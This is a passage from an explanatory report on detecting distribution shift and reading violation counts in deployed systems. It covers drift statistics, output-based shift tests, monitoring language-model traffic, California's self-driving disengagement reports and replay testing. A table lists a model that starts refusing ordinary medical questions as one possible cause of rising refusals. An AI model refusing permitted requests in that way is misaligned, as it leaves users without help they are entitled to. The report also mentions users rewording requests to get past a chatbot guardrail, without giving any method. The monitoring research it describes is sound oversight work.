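Here p_i is the baseline share of band *i* and q_i is the recent share. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that values below 0.1 are usually read as no substantial change, values between 0.1 and 0.25 as a small change, and higher values as a substantial change. The four bands in the example add up to about 0.08, so an operator following this rule would ignore the faulty thermostat.

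The review also cites research that criticises these cut-offs for ignoring the sample size and the number of bands. With ten bands and 100 requests in each sample, PSI averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed. With four bands and 1,000 requests in each sample, PSI rarely exceeds 0.02 by chance, so a value of 0.08 is strong evidence of a change. A band with no requests makes the logarithm undefined, so operators usually merge it with its neighbour.

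Both measures compare one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of the days are cold, with cool rooms, and the other half are warm, with warm rooms. After a fault, the rooms are warm on cold days and cool on warm days. The outdoor and indoor readings each have the same distribution as before, so the KS gap and the PSI are zero for both.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect this change. It uses a kernel, k(x, y), which is a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones:

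MMD² = average k within the baseline + average k within the recent batch − 2 · average k between the two

A common kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For example, one batch could contain a cold day with cool rooms, (−1, −1), and a warm day with warm rooms, (1, 1), while the other contains the two faulty combinations, (−1, 1) and (1, −1). With σ = 4, the average similarity is 0.57 within each batch and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is about 0.40. If the two distributions were the same, MMD² would differ from zero only by chance.

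To judge whether an MMD value is significant, the operator pools the readings, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large. MMD requires a lot of computation because it compares every pair of readings, and two batches of 10,000 readings contain about 200 million pairs.

### Testing the model's outputs instead of its inputs

An X-ray image can contain a million pixels. Testing each pixel separately would require an extreme correction for multiple tests, and MMD loses power when there are so many features. *Black-box shift detection* avoids both problems by running the images through the existing model and comparing the distributions of its outputs.

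Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proposed the method for *label shift*, in which the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a program flags 90% of X-rays from ill patients and 20% from healthy ones. If a share π of patients are ill, the share of flagged images is:

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

With 10% of patients ill, the program flags 27% of images. If the flagged share rises to 34%, solving the equation gives π = 20%, so illness has become twice as common. The equation accounts for the program's errors. But if a program flags half the images in both groups, it flags 50% whatever π is, so π cannot be estimated from the flagged share. Lipton and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often the program predicts each class for inputs of each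 true class.

If a new X-ray machine makes all images brighter, the program may flag more of them even though illness is no more common. The test would still correctly detect a change, but the 20% estimate would be wrong.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared this approach with alternatives on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They added noise, rotated and enlarged images, removed examples of one class, and made small changes designed to fool the classifier. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the images and tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level. The table shows the percentage of shifts that the main methods detected.

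| Method | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, KS | 47 | 65 | 70 | 79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43 | 53 | 61 | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 33 | 49 | 56 | 77 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 36 | 47 | 54 | 72 |
| Domain classifier | 21 | 42 | 51 | 67 |

Here, an untrained autoencoder is a network with random weights that compresses each image to 32 numbers. A domain classifier is a model trained to tell old images from new ones. If it succeeds more often than chance, the distribution has changed.

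The classifier's own probabilities gave the best results at nearly every sample size. They beat the next-best method by 12 percentage points at 500 images but by only two at 10,000. Using only the predicted class detected just 40% of shifts at 500 images. Most deployed classifiers already produce these probabilities, so using them also takes less extra computation than most of the other methods.

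Large shifts were much easier to detect than small ones. With 20 images, the method detected 54% of large shifts and no small ones. It needed 10,000 images to detect 54% of small shifts. It also performed poorly when only a tenth of the images had changed, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that judging images individually may work better in that case.

These experiments used artificial shifts and fixed batches, so they provide little evidence about performance on a continuous stream of real images. The choice of tool can also depend on speed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three open-source tools for use on drones and found a trade-off between detection performance and processing time.

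### Harmless and harmful shifts

All these tests measure change, which may be harmless. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on photographs of objects from one side received photographs from the other side. The tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a shift, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, where the sixes slant differently. This shift did not harm the classifier's performance either.

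As with violation rates, large samples make even trivial changes statistically significant. With a million requests in each batch, the KS test can detect a change as small as 0.05 kW in the heating controller's average request.

A serious failure can also go undetected because it affects too few commands. Suppose one thermostat accounts for 1% of a building's commands and fails completely. The cumulative distribution of commands for the whole building can then shift by at most one percentage point, and the KS test needs about 37,000 commands in each batch to detect that. If the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes, the inputs may not shift at all.

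*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by young users suddenly drop, which sets off a drift alarm that would look the same for any of three causes. An advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers may have changed the mix of visitors, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed young users' behaviour, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, in which case the engineers must repair the pipeline.

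A monitoring system can weight a change in the inputs by the errors it probably causes. Suppose 10% of inputs move from a group in which the model errs 2% of the time to one in which it errs 3% of the time. The overall error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. If only 2% of inputs leave the first group, but they move to one with a 30% error rate, the overall rate rises by 0.56 points, more than five times as much.

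This requires an estimate of the model's errors. Rabanser and colleagues used their domain classifier to pick out the images most typical of the new data, then checked the model's answers on those. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample.

Amoukou and colleagues, who detect harmful shifts by using a second model to estimate the first one's errors, showed that rough estimates can be enough. In tests with artificial shifts in four datasets, the second models explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. Averaging their estimates found 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. Counting the estimates above a threshold found 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of the alarms were false. Counting works better because the second model only has to separate large errors from small ones. On the census data described earlier, where the shifts were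 natural, the same method found fewer than half of the harmful ones.

A small sample labelled with correct answers can reduce this dependence on the second model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses such a sample to correct the estimated error rate. If the estimate is 4% overall, but the true rate on the labelled sample is 1.5 points higher than the estimate for that sample, the corrected rate is 5.5%.

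Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues instead reproduce the observed change in old data whose correct answers are known (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). For the heating controller, an engineer could give cold mornings more weight in last year's data to imitate a cold winter, or subtract two degrees from one thermostat's readings to imitate a fault. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, treating population changes and data faults separately generally improved the estimates of current performance and of the benefit of a repair.

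### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the search for harmful shifts with the betting approach described in the previous section. Its monitor gives each new case a strangeness score, such as the difference between the model's prediction and the correct answer. It then converts the score's rank among those from a calibration set into a p-value. If only two of 99 calibration scores are larger, the p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03. When nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor bets against this even spread, and a large gain raises an alarm.

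The standard version of this monitor also reacts to harmless changes in the inputs. WATCH tries to adapt to them by weighting the calibration set to resemble the new inputs. If cold mornings rise from 10% to 30% of cases, each old cold morning counts three times and each other case about 0.78 times. A second monitor examines only the inputs and decides when the weighting should start. The two monitors together suggest a diagnosis:

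- If only the input monitor reacts, the inputs have changed but the model still copes.
- If both react, the inputs have changed too much for the weighting to correct.
- If only the main monitor reacts, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

On image data, slightly brightening fewer than half of the pictures set off the standard monitor but not WATCH. Strongly brightening most pictures set off both. For harmful changes in three tabular datasets, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations. With the same limit on false alarms, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks errors directly, took 537, 603 and 803. The standard betting monitor was about as fast as WATCH, so WATCH's weighting reduces needless alarms but does not speed up detection. When Prinster and colleagues compared versions that tolerate an occasional false alarm, most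 of the advantage over Podkopaev and Ramdas disappeared, and on one dataset their method was slightly slower.

WATCH's main monitor needs the correct answer for each case, so it works better for forecasts that the operator can soon check than for diagnoses that take months to confirm. Its guarantee for input shifts also assumes independent observations. Han and Qu found that a similar monitor raised an alarm in every run on real time series, which is a reason to test WATCH's monitor on normal data first. Early versions of the paper omitted a condition from the general theory, which Prinster and colleagues have since added. The condition holds automatically in the setting that WATCH tests, so the omission does not affect the experimental results.

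### Watching important subgroups

An operator can find the failed thermostat much sooner by testing its commands separately than by testing the building's total, where the fault would take almost four days to show up. The thermostat issues about 100 commands a day. Even with a correction for testing 20 thermostats at once, a KS gap of 0.26 between two batches of 100 is significant, and a complete failure would probably produce a much larger gap.

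Subgroups also help when the overall error rate is low but the model is known to be weak on certain inputs. Amoukou and colleagues trained an image model that performed badly on men with blond hair, then gradually showed it more pictures of them. Counting high estimated errors raised an alarm soon after counting high true errors would have. An operator who already knew about the weakness could have tracked the share of such pictures instead.

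However, someone has to choose the groups, and a failure may occur in one that nobody defined. Small groups contain few cases, and each group adds another test. A sensible starting point is therefore the groups in which errors are frequent or serious.

### Language-model traffic

The outputs of a language model are free text, so the operator must first turn them into something measurable. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), monitoring tools now mostly use the KS test for continuous measures, such as length, and the PSI for categories, such as format. The table lists four common measures and explains why none of them identifies a cause by itself.

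| Measure | Possible change in the model | Possible change in the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | It refuses ordinary medical questions | More users ask for forbidden help |
| Length | It cuts answers short | More users want one-line replies |
| Format | It stops using the layout a program expects | More users ask for tables |
| Embeddings | Its answers stray from the topic | A news event brings new topics |

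These measures can reveal changes that error counts miss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 noticed changes in its coding style and in how it followed instructions, without any announced update. Developers reported the changes on forums about a week after they began, and no monitoring alarm had gone off. The paper recommends tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones.

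For categories, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes measures such as *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in share. Suppose answers were 70% prose, 20% lists and 10% code, and are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The total variation is 10%, which is the smallest share of answers that would have to change category to restore the old mix. If refusals of medical questions double while refusals of programming questions fall, the overall refusal rate may stay the same, so the operator needs to count refusals separately for each topic.

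An *embedding* represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Naveed and colleagues list comparing embeddings as one technique for detecting a change in meaning. The operator can apply MMD to two batches of embeddings, or measure how close each text is to a set of reference texts. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) takes the second approach with the prompts that agents receive, but it set its alarm thresholds on only 100 synthetic prompts, 50 of them normal. Even if none of those 50 had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%. Replacing the embedding model also changes all the numbers, so the operator would have to recompute the baseline.

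Many operators use another language model to judge the quality of answers, and that judge can change too. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations, records the judge's identity with each run's average score and alarm rate, then compares them with two earlier periods. *MOSS* reports that changing the prompt or response format could noticeably alter the judge's accuracy, so a fall in scores may come from the judge rather than from worse answers.

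Privacy rules may prevent engineers from reading the conversations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that serves hundreds of millions of users. Inside a protected environment, the system labels each request by 21 properties. A language model assigns 17 of the labels, such as purpose and desired format, and ordinary software measures the other four, such as length. Only the labels leave the environment. The system compares the distribution of these labels with that of a test set, giving more weight to properties that experts consider important, such as purpose, and less to properties that largely duplicate others.

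An old hand-made test set for spreadsheet requests scored 0.28 for similarity to real requests, and a new synthetic set scored 0.92, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no closer than chance. The assistant's average accuracy grade was 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one, so the old set had probably made the assistant look better than it was in use. Levit and colleagues also found that a request's purpose and length consistently predicted users' ratings, while the desired format gave unstable results. For that product, a shift in the formats users want would be weak evidence of falling quality.

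Labels like these also help explain changes in the answers. Suppose chat replies average 200 tokens (short pieces of text) and long documents average 1,000. If documents rise from 12.5% to 22.5% of requests, the average answer grows from 300 to 380 tokens. A test on all traffic will probably detect a shift, even though the answers to each kind of request are as long as before.

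## How uncontrolled inputs change the meaning of a violation count

The heating controller's operator sets the maximum request but cannot choose the weather or the tenants' habits. Such *uncontrolled inputs*, which come from users or the environment, affect how often a system reaches its limits. To measure their effect, the operator can divide the commands into groups, such as normal and cold weather. If V is a violation and g a group, the overall violation rate is:

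P(V) = Σ P(g) · P(V|g)

P(g) is the group's share of all commands, and P(V|g) is the violation rate within the group. The overall rate can therefore rise because the shares change, the group rates change, or both. The table applies this to the office building.

| | Cold share | Rate in normal weather | Rate in cold weather | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 0.10% | 1.10% | 0.20% |
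| Colder month, same controller | 22% | 0.10% | 1.10% | 0.32% |
| Same weather, faulty controller | 10% | 0.16% | 1.76% | 0.32% |

At 10,000 commands a day, the colder month and the faulty controller both produce 32 clips, so the operator cannot distinguish them by the total, however many days of data they collect. The operator can distinguish them by the group rates, but these take longer to measure. The baseline mix includes 1,000 cold-weather commands a day, and the limiter would clip about 11 of them if the controller were sound and about 18 if it were faulty. Chance could explain that difference on a single day, but it would rarely explain the difference over a week, when the expected counts are 77 and 123.

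The overall rate can also stay steady because two changes offset each other. If the cold share rises to 22% while an update cuts the group rates to about 0.06% and 0.69%, the overall rate stays at 0.20%.

### Standardising to a fixed mix

*Standardisation* removes the effect of a changing mix by applying the current group rates to the baseline shares:

Standardised rate = Σ P₀(g) · P₁(V|g)

The subscript 0 marks the baseline period and 1 marks the current one. The standardised rate is 0.20% for the colder month and 0.32% for the faulty controller. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates between countries with different age structures.

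The choice of mix matters when the group rates move in opposite directions. If an update lowers the normal-weather rate to 0.05% but raises the cold-weather rate to 1.4%, the standardised rate falls from 0.20% to 0.185% under the baseline mix but rises from 0.32% to 0.35% under the colder month's mix. The operator should therefore fix the mix in advance and also check the group rates.

Standardisation also fails if the groups depend on a faulty instrument. An outdoor thermometer that reads several degrees low puts many mild mornings in the cold group. The controller treats them as cold too, so the cold-weather rate stays near 1.1% and the fault looks like a cold month. Readings from a nearby weather station would reveal the fault. More generally, an unchanged controller that computes its requests only from recorded inputs gives the same request for the same inputs, so if the operator groups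 commands by all those inputs, every rise in violations will look like a change in the mix of inputs.

An unrecorded cause can make a controller look worse than it is. If this month's cold mornings are windier than last year's, the building loses more heat and the violation rate in cold weather rises. An operator with no record of the wind may blame the controller.

Some groups may be empty. In July, for example, there are no cold-weather commands, so the operator cannot calculate a current rate for that group. The operator can still compare the normal-weather commands, but these account for 90% of the baseline commands and only 45% of the baseline clips.

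An operator who chooses the groups after seeing the data can mistake chance variation for a pattern, for the same reason that many separate charts produce more false alarms than one. It is safer to choose the groups beforehand, or to confirm a surprising result on later data.

Conditions can also shift within a group. Suppose half of the baseline's cold-weather commands came during light frost, with a clip rate of 0.2%, and half during hard frost, with a rate of 2%. The group's overall rate is then 1.1%. If hard frost grows to 87% of the group, the overall rate rises to 1.76%, as in the table, even though the controller is sound. Finer groups would reveal the shift, but more of them would be empty.

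### Attributing a change to several causes

The mix and the group rates can also change together. If the cold share rises to 22% and the fault occurs in the same month, the overall rate is 0.51%, 0.31 percentage points above the baseline. The weather alone would add 0.12 points, and the fault alone would add the same amount. The remaining 0.07 points arise because the fault causes more clips in cold weather.

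How much each cause receives depends on the order of the calculation. If the operator changes the mix first, the weather accounts for 0.12 points and the fault for 0.19. In the opposite order, the figures swap. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages over all possible orders:

φ_j = average over all orders of [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

Here T is the set of changes made before change *j*, and v(T) is their combined effect on the violation rate. In this example, the weather and the fault each receive about 0.16 points. A contribution can be negative, as when an improved controller offsets colder weather.

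*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) extends this to systems with many variables. Its method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. The graph splits the system into *mechanisms*, each of which gives the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. In the building, one mechanism produces the weather, another the indoor temperature and a third the controller's request. The method replaces old mechanisms with new ones and uses Shapley values to divide the resulting change among the mechanisms.

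The method assumes that the graph is correct and has not changed. Budhathoki and colleagues also exclude adversarial changes, so the method may not suit cases where a tenant manipulates a thermostat with an ice pack. Because of random variation, two samples from an unchanged mechanism give slightly different estimates, and the method then attributes part of the change to that mechanism. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest first testing whether each variable still differs between the two periods once its direct causes are taken into account, and if it doesn't, its contribution is zero.

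In simulations with known true contributions, a linear model that matched the data gave estimates close to the truth. A more flexible model gave larger errors, which grew with the size of the change. Budhathoki and colleagues also applied the method to 30,718 records from 1994 US census data to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. It attributed the gap mainly to differences in occupation between men and women with the same level of education. They call for more detailed data and suggest that differences in subjects studied may play a part. If they do, the method assigned the effect of subject studied, which was not recorded, to occupation.

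*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2022) attributes changes in a model's average loss to shifts in the mechanisms that generate the data. The method also suits a violation log, but it assumes that someone knows the causal graph, that the log includes every variable in the system, and that the mechanisms shift independently. It reweights old data to imitate the new conditions, so those conditions must also have occurred in the old data. For example, if the baseline period had no hard frost, the method cannot estimate how the old controller would have handled one.

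Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show why the graph is necessary. A model predicts *y* as φx, and its loss is the squared error. In one system, *x* causes *y* and the mean of *x* shifts; in the other, *y* causes *x* and the mean of *y* shifts. With φ = 0.5 and a shift in the mean from 1 to 3, the average loss rises by 2 in both systems, but the correct attribution is to *x* in the first and to *y* in the second. Engineers generally cannot determine the direction of cause from observational data alone, so they have to supply it from their knowledge of the system.

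Later work reduces the amount of computation but still needs the graph. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares Shapley values, which require estimates for 2^(K+1) combinations of changes, with a method that follows the causal order and requires only K. For K = 10, Shapley values require 2,048 estimates and the causal-order method requires ten. The causal-order method leaves out the other possible orders, so in the building it would assign 0.12 points to the weather and 0.19 to the fault. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), which describes the method of Budhathoki and colleagues, also starts from "a correctly assumed causal graph".

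### Changes in exposure, users and feedback

The calculations so far assume that exposure keeps the same meaning. After a software update, the controller might no longer send a command when the request has not changed. If this removes 4,000 of the 10,000 daily commands, and the limiter would have clipped none of those 4,000, the same 20 clips give a rate of 0.33% instead of 0.2%. An operator who knows only the rate might look for a fault in the controller.

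Users can change their behaviour in response to a limit. For example, 100 people a week might ask a chatbot for something its operator forbids, and a guardrail might refuse 80 of them. A month later, 30 of those 80 have given up and another 30 have found wording that gets through. Refusals have fallen from 80 to 20 a week and breaches have risen from 20 to 50, although the guardrail has not changed. An operator who counted only refusals might think the system had improved.

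A system's own actions can also alter its later inputs. Leest and colleagues treat studying such feedback loops as part of checking whether a model still meets its goals, and Rao and colleagues list feedback between people and AI as hard to monitor. In the building, a clipped request leaves a room colder, so the controller's next request may be larger and exceed the maximum too. If each clip has a 50% chance of causing another, each initial clip results in an average of two clips, including itself, so ten initial clips a day produce 20. The count reaches 32 if there are 16 initial clips, or if there are still ten but an open window raises the chance of a repeat to 69%. Counting episodes, each made up of an initial clip and its repeats, separately from clips would distinguish the two cases.

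### Hidden outcomes and incentives

After the limiter reduces a request from 93.1 kW to 88.8 kW, nobody can observe what 93.1 kW would have done to the boiler, so nobody can tell from the log how many clips prevented damage and how many only left rooms cold. An engineer could simulate the larger request, but the result would depend on the simulator.

This gap can carry over into later models. If engineers retrain the controller on the commands that the boiler received, no training example exceeds 88.8 kW, so the new controller may seldom request more, even when the building needs it. Clips would then nearly disappear from the log even though the rooms stayed cold.

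Rewarding low counts also distorts them. Rao and colleagues list organisational incentives and culture among the challenges to monitoring. A building manager whose bonus depends on fewer clips could raise the maximum from 88.8 kW to 95 kW. With the distribution of requests used earlier, clips would fall from 20 a day to about two without any improvement in the controller. The log would show this change because it records the limit's version, but it would not show a decision to switch to manual control on the coldest mornings. Judging staff on whether they investigate violations and fix the causes can avoid some of this pressure.

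### California's disengagement reports

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report *disengagements*. The former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined these as deactivations of the autonomous mode that followed a failure or were needed for safe operation. In most tests, this meant a safety driver took control. Many disengagements resemble attempted violations because the driver acts before a possible accident.

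*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, reports more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Companies had to describe the circumstances and location of each disengagement. They did not have to report driving on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or tests of systems that leave more of the driving to a person. The department warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

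A hypothetical comparison shows why. Each of two companies drives 100,000 miles.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Freeway miles | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| City disengagements | 64 (one per 1,250 miles) | 20 (one per 1,000 miles) |
| Freeway disengagements | 0.8 (one per 25,000 miles) | 4 (one per 20,000 miles) |
| Total expected | about 65 | 24 |

Company A's cars need fewer interventions per mile on both kinds of road, yet its total is 2.7 times as high because it drives mostly in the city. To standardise the figures, a reader would need each company's mileage on each kind of road, not just the location of every disengagement.

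The companies may also have counted different events. The former rule referred to failures and to interventions needed for safety. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old reporting requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company with cautious drivers and a broad reading of the rule would report more disengagements than one with the same cars and a narrow reading.

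A fault in a check can even cause a disengagement. The shutdown of a Pony.ai test car's driving system in October 2021 created a danger, and the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position.

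Companies also had to report disengagements during testing, but not during commercial service under a deployment permit. Waymo, the robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 22 million a year. That yearly average is more than twice the test miles that all companies together reported for 2024–25, so much of Waymo's driving probably never entered the disengagement figures. The California Legislature's bill *AB 3061* (2024) proposed a separate law on reporting incidents with autonomous vehicles.

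Local officials were also concerned about cars that stopped in traffic. In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request for citywide commercial service. It cited emergency calls about blocked streets and erratic driving, and warned that the reported incidents were probably only a fraction of the total. Most reports were of stops late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses would not think to call the emergency number. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV knew of such stops only from social media and the news.

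The companies raised a different objection to the measure, arguing that drivers often disengage the system for routine or discretionary reasons, so the count has little direct connection with safety. They opposed expanding the reports and proposed counting system failures instead. The California DMV agreed and abolished disengagement reporting.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement on 28 April 2026, and TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives the same day as the effective date. The main new reports for testing start 120 days later, on 26 August, so at most three monthly reports were due by early December. The table lists the main measures.

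| Measure | What companies report |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a fault or degradation prevents reliable driving |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone must retrieve or drive it |
| Hard braking | A car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking at over 5 m/s² for at least half a second |
| Mileage | Miles driven in autonomous mode |

Most of the new reports also cover deployed cars, which closes much of the earlier gap. Hard-braking reports cover only testing on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, so their natural denominator is test mileage on those roads.

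The new count of system failures excludes precautionary takeovers. This removes many harmless events, but the count now depends on whether the company decides that a failure caused the takeover. If a driver intervenes before the system shows any fault, there may be no record. If the new failure figures are lower than the old disengagement figures, the narrower definition would account for at least part of the drop. The California DMV's rule limits companies' discretion in one way, by requiring them to report every such failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened.

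Misuse, a change in conditions or degradation can each immobilise a car. In 2023, activists stopped the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which was misuse. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and Waymo cars stopped on the roads. This was a change in conditions, though the company later updated its software to handle dark signals better. A broken sensor would be degradation. The new reports include whether several cars from one company stopped at once, which would help to identify a power cut but could also indicate a software fault across the fleet.

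The mix changed again in November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed such trips in five of its 13 operating areas. While the pause lasts, Waymo's cars cannot enter freeway construction zones, so a count of zero such events is not evidence that the company has solved the problem. Its overall rates before and after the pause are also hard to compare.

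### Reading a low or zero count

A falling count may mean that the system is safer, that its inputs are easier, or that the check has stopped working properly. The table shows three ways the building's daily clips could fall from 20 to 12.

| Explanation | Cold share | Rate in normal weather | Rate in cold weather | Clips a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder weather | 2% | 0.10% | 1.10% | 12 |
| Better controller | 10% | 0.06% | 0.66% | 12 |
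| Limiter misses 40% of excessive requests | 10% | 0.06% | 0.66% | 12 |

The group rates identify the milder weather, but they can't distinguish the better controller from the broken limiter. To tell those two apart, the operator needs the raw requests. Requests above 88.8 kW are less common with the better controller, but with the broken limiter they are as common as before and some reach the boiler. If the log stores only clipped requests, the operator can instead test the limiter by sending it a request that it should clip.

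The meaning of a zero count depends on the count the operator expected. If a working system averages 20 independent clips a day, it will go a day without one about once in 500 million days. If the logger fails even once in 1,000 days, a failed logger is a far more likely explanation for a zero, unless someone has switched off the heating. But if breaches occur on average once every 50 days, about 98% of days will have none when everything works, so a day without one provides almost no evidence that the logger is working or that the system has become safer.

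California's new rules require companies to report when a month has passed without a system failure. Readers can then tell a zero from a missing report, but a failure that both the driver and the car's diagnostics missed will still go unreported.

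## Testing whether the model or its conditions changed

If the clip rate in the office building rises from 0.2% to 0.32%, the operator can tell whether the weather or the controller changed by comparing rates within each kind of weather, but only if the log records the weather correctly. The operator can also run one of the four tests in the table, each of which holds part of the situation fixed.

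| Test | What stays the same | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stored inputs | A change in the model or its software | Sensor faults and new conditions |
| Fixed test set | Chosen inputs with known answers | A change in the quality of outputs | Cases outside the set |
| Side-by-side run | Live inputs | A difference between versions | What happens when the new version acts |
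| Random assignment | Conditions, on average | The effect of putting a version in control | Faults that the versions share |

### Replaying stored inputs

*Replay* means running stored inputs through a system again and comparing the new outputs with the earlier ones. Suppose the operator kept 100,000 inputs from the normal period, about ten days of commands, and the limiter clipped 200 of the resulting requests. If nothing has degraded, replaying these inputs through today's software should also produce about 200 clips, however cold the weather is now. If a software update has raised the clip rates in both normal and cold weather by 60%, the replay will produce about 320.

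The operator should compare individual commands as well as totals, because an update might prevent 60 of the 200 old clips and cause 60 new ones, leaving the total unchanged.

Many deployed models are frozen, meaning their parameters no longer change. A frozen model that is also deterministic always computes the same output from the same input, so if a replay produces different requests, the cause must be in the surrounding software. For example, an engineer may have loaded the wrong model file, or the code that converts temperatures may contain a new error.

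To narrow down where the change occurred, the operator can store both the raw thermometer messages and the prepared numbers that enter the model.

| Clips from raw messages | Clips from prepared inputs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 200 | The code that prepares the inputs |
| 320 | 320 | The model file or the software that runs it |
| 200 | 200 | The sensors, the weather or the tenants |

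The loose thermometer belongs in the last row. The stored readings date from before it came loose, so they do not contain the fault.

A frozen model can also become less accurate as the world changes, and replaying old inputs will not reveal this. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives an example for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model trained on patients from 2008–2010 is applied to 100 intensive-care patients from 2017–2019, 11 of whom have sepsis. It would miss one more of the 11 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89 than if it performed as well as it did on patients from 2008–2010.

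Language models are harder to replay because they usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution. Even the probabilities can differ between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: other requests processed in the same batch affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different hardware. An operator therefore has to replay each prompt several times and compare the distributions of answers.

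### When the system's actions shape its inputs

A replay tests a new version on recorded conditions that resulted partly from the old version's actions. Suppose the old controller starts heating at 06:00. At 07:00 the rooms are still at 15 °C, so it requests 93 kW, which the limiter clips. A new version starts heating at 04:00, so the rooms would reach 18 °C by 07:00 and it would request less power. But the replay gives it the recorded 15 °C, so it also requests 93 kW, and the operator counts a clip that would not occur if the new version were running in the building.

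Replay can also hide a fault. If the new version always requested slightly too little heat, the rooms would gradually cool until its requests exceeded the maximum. In the replay, every step starts from the recorded room temperature, so the shortfall never builds up.

Conversations pose the same problem, because a user's second message responds to the old model's first answer and may make no sense after the new model's answer.

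For such systems, replay is still a sound way to check whether the software computes the same output in a given situation, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a new version will reach its limits. Engineers need a live test or a simulator to estimate that, and the simulator may itself be wrong.

### One model and two data pipelines

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used a related method to separate a data problem from a change in patients. It examined a University of Michigan model that predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection, in hospital. The researchers had trained the model on data from a research database, which receives records after a delay and further processing, but in live use the model received data from a faster pipeline. Clinicians did not see the live scores, so the scores could not alter the results by influencing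 treatment.

The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.778 on research data from 2019–20 and 0.767 in live use in 2020–21. To explain the gap, Ötles and colleagues extracted the 2020–21 data again through the research pipeline and ran the same model on it, which gave an AUROC of 0.783.

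- Effect of the year, with the same pipeline: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- Effect of the pipeline, with the same year: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016
- Total gap: 0.011

By this measure of how well the model ranked patients, the live pipeline accounted for the whole decline, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The change of year accounted for most of the worsening in the Brier score, which measures how far predicted risks lie from actual outcomes. The score rose from 0.163 to 0.186 with the change of year, then to 0.189 with the change of pipeline.

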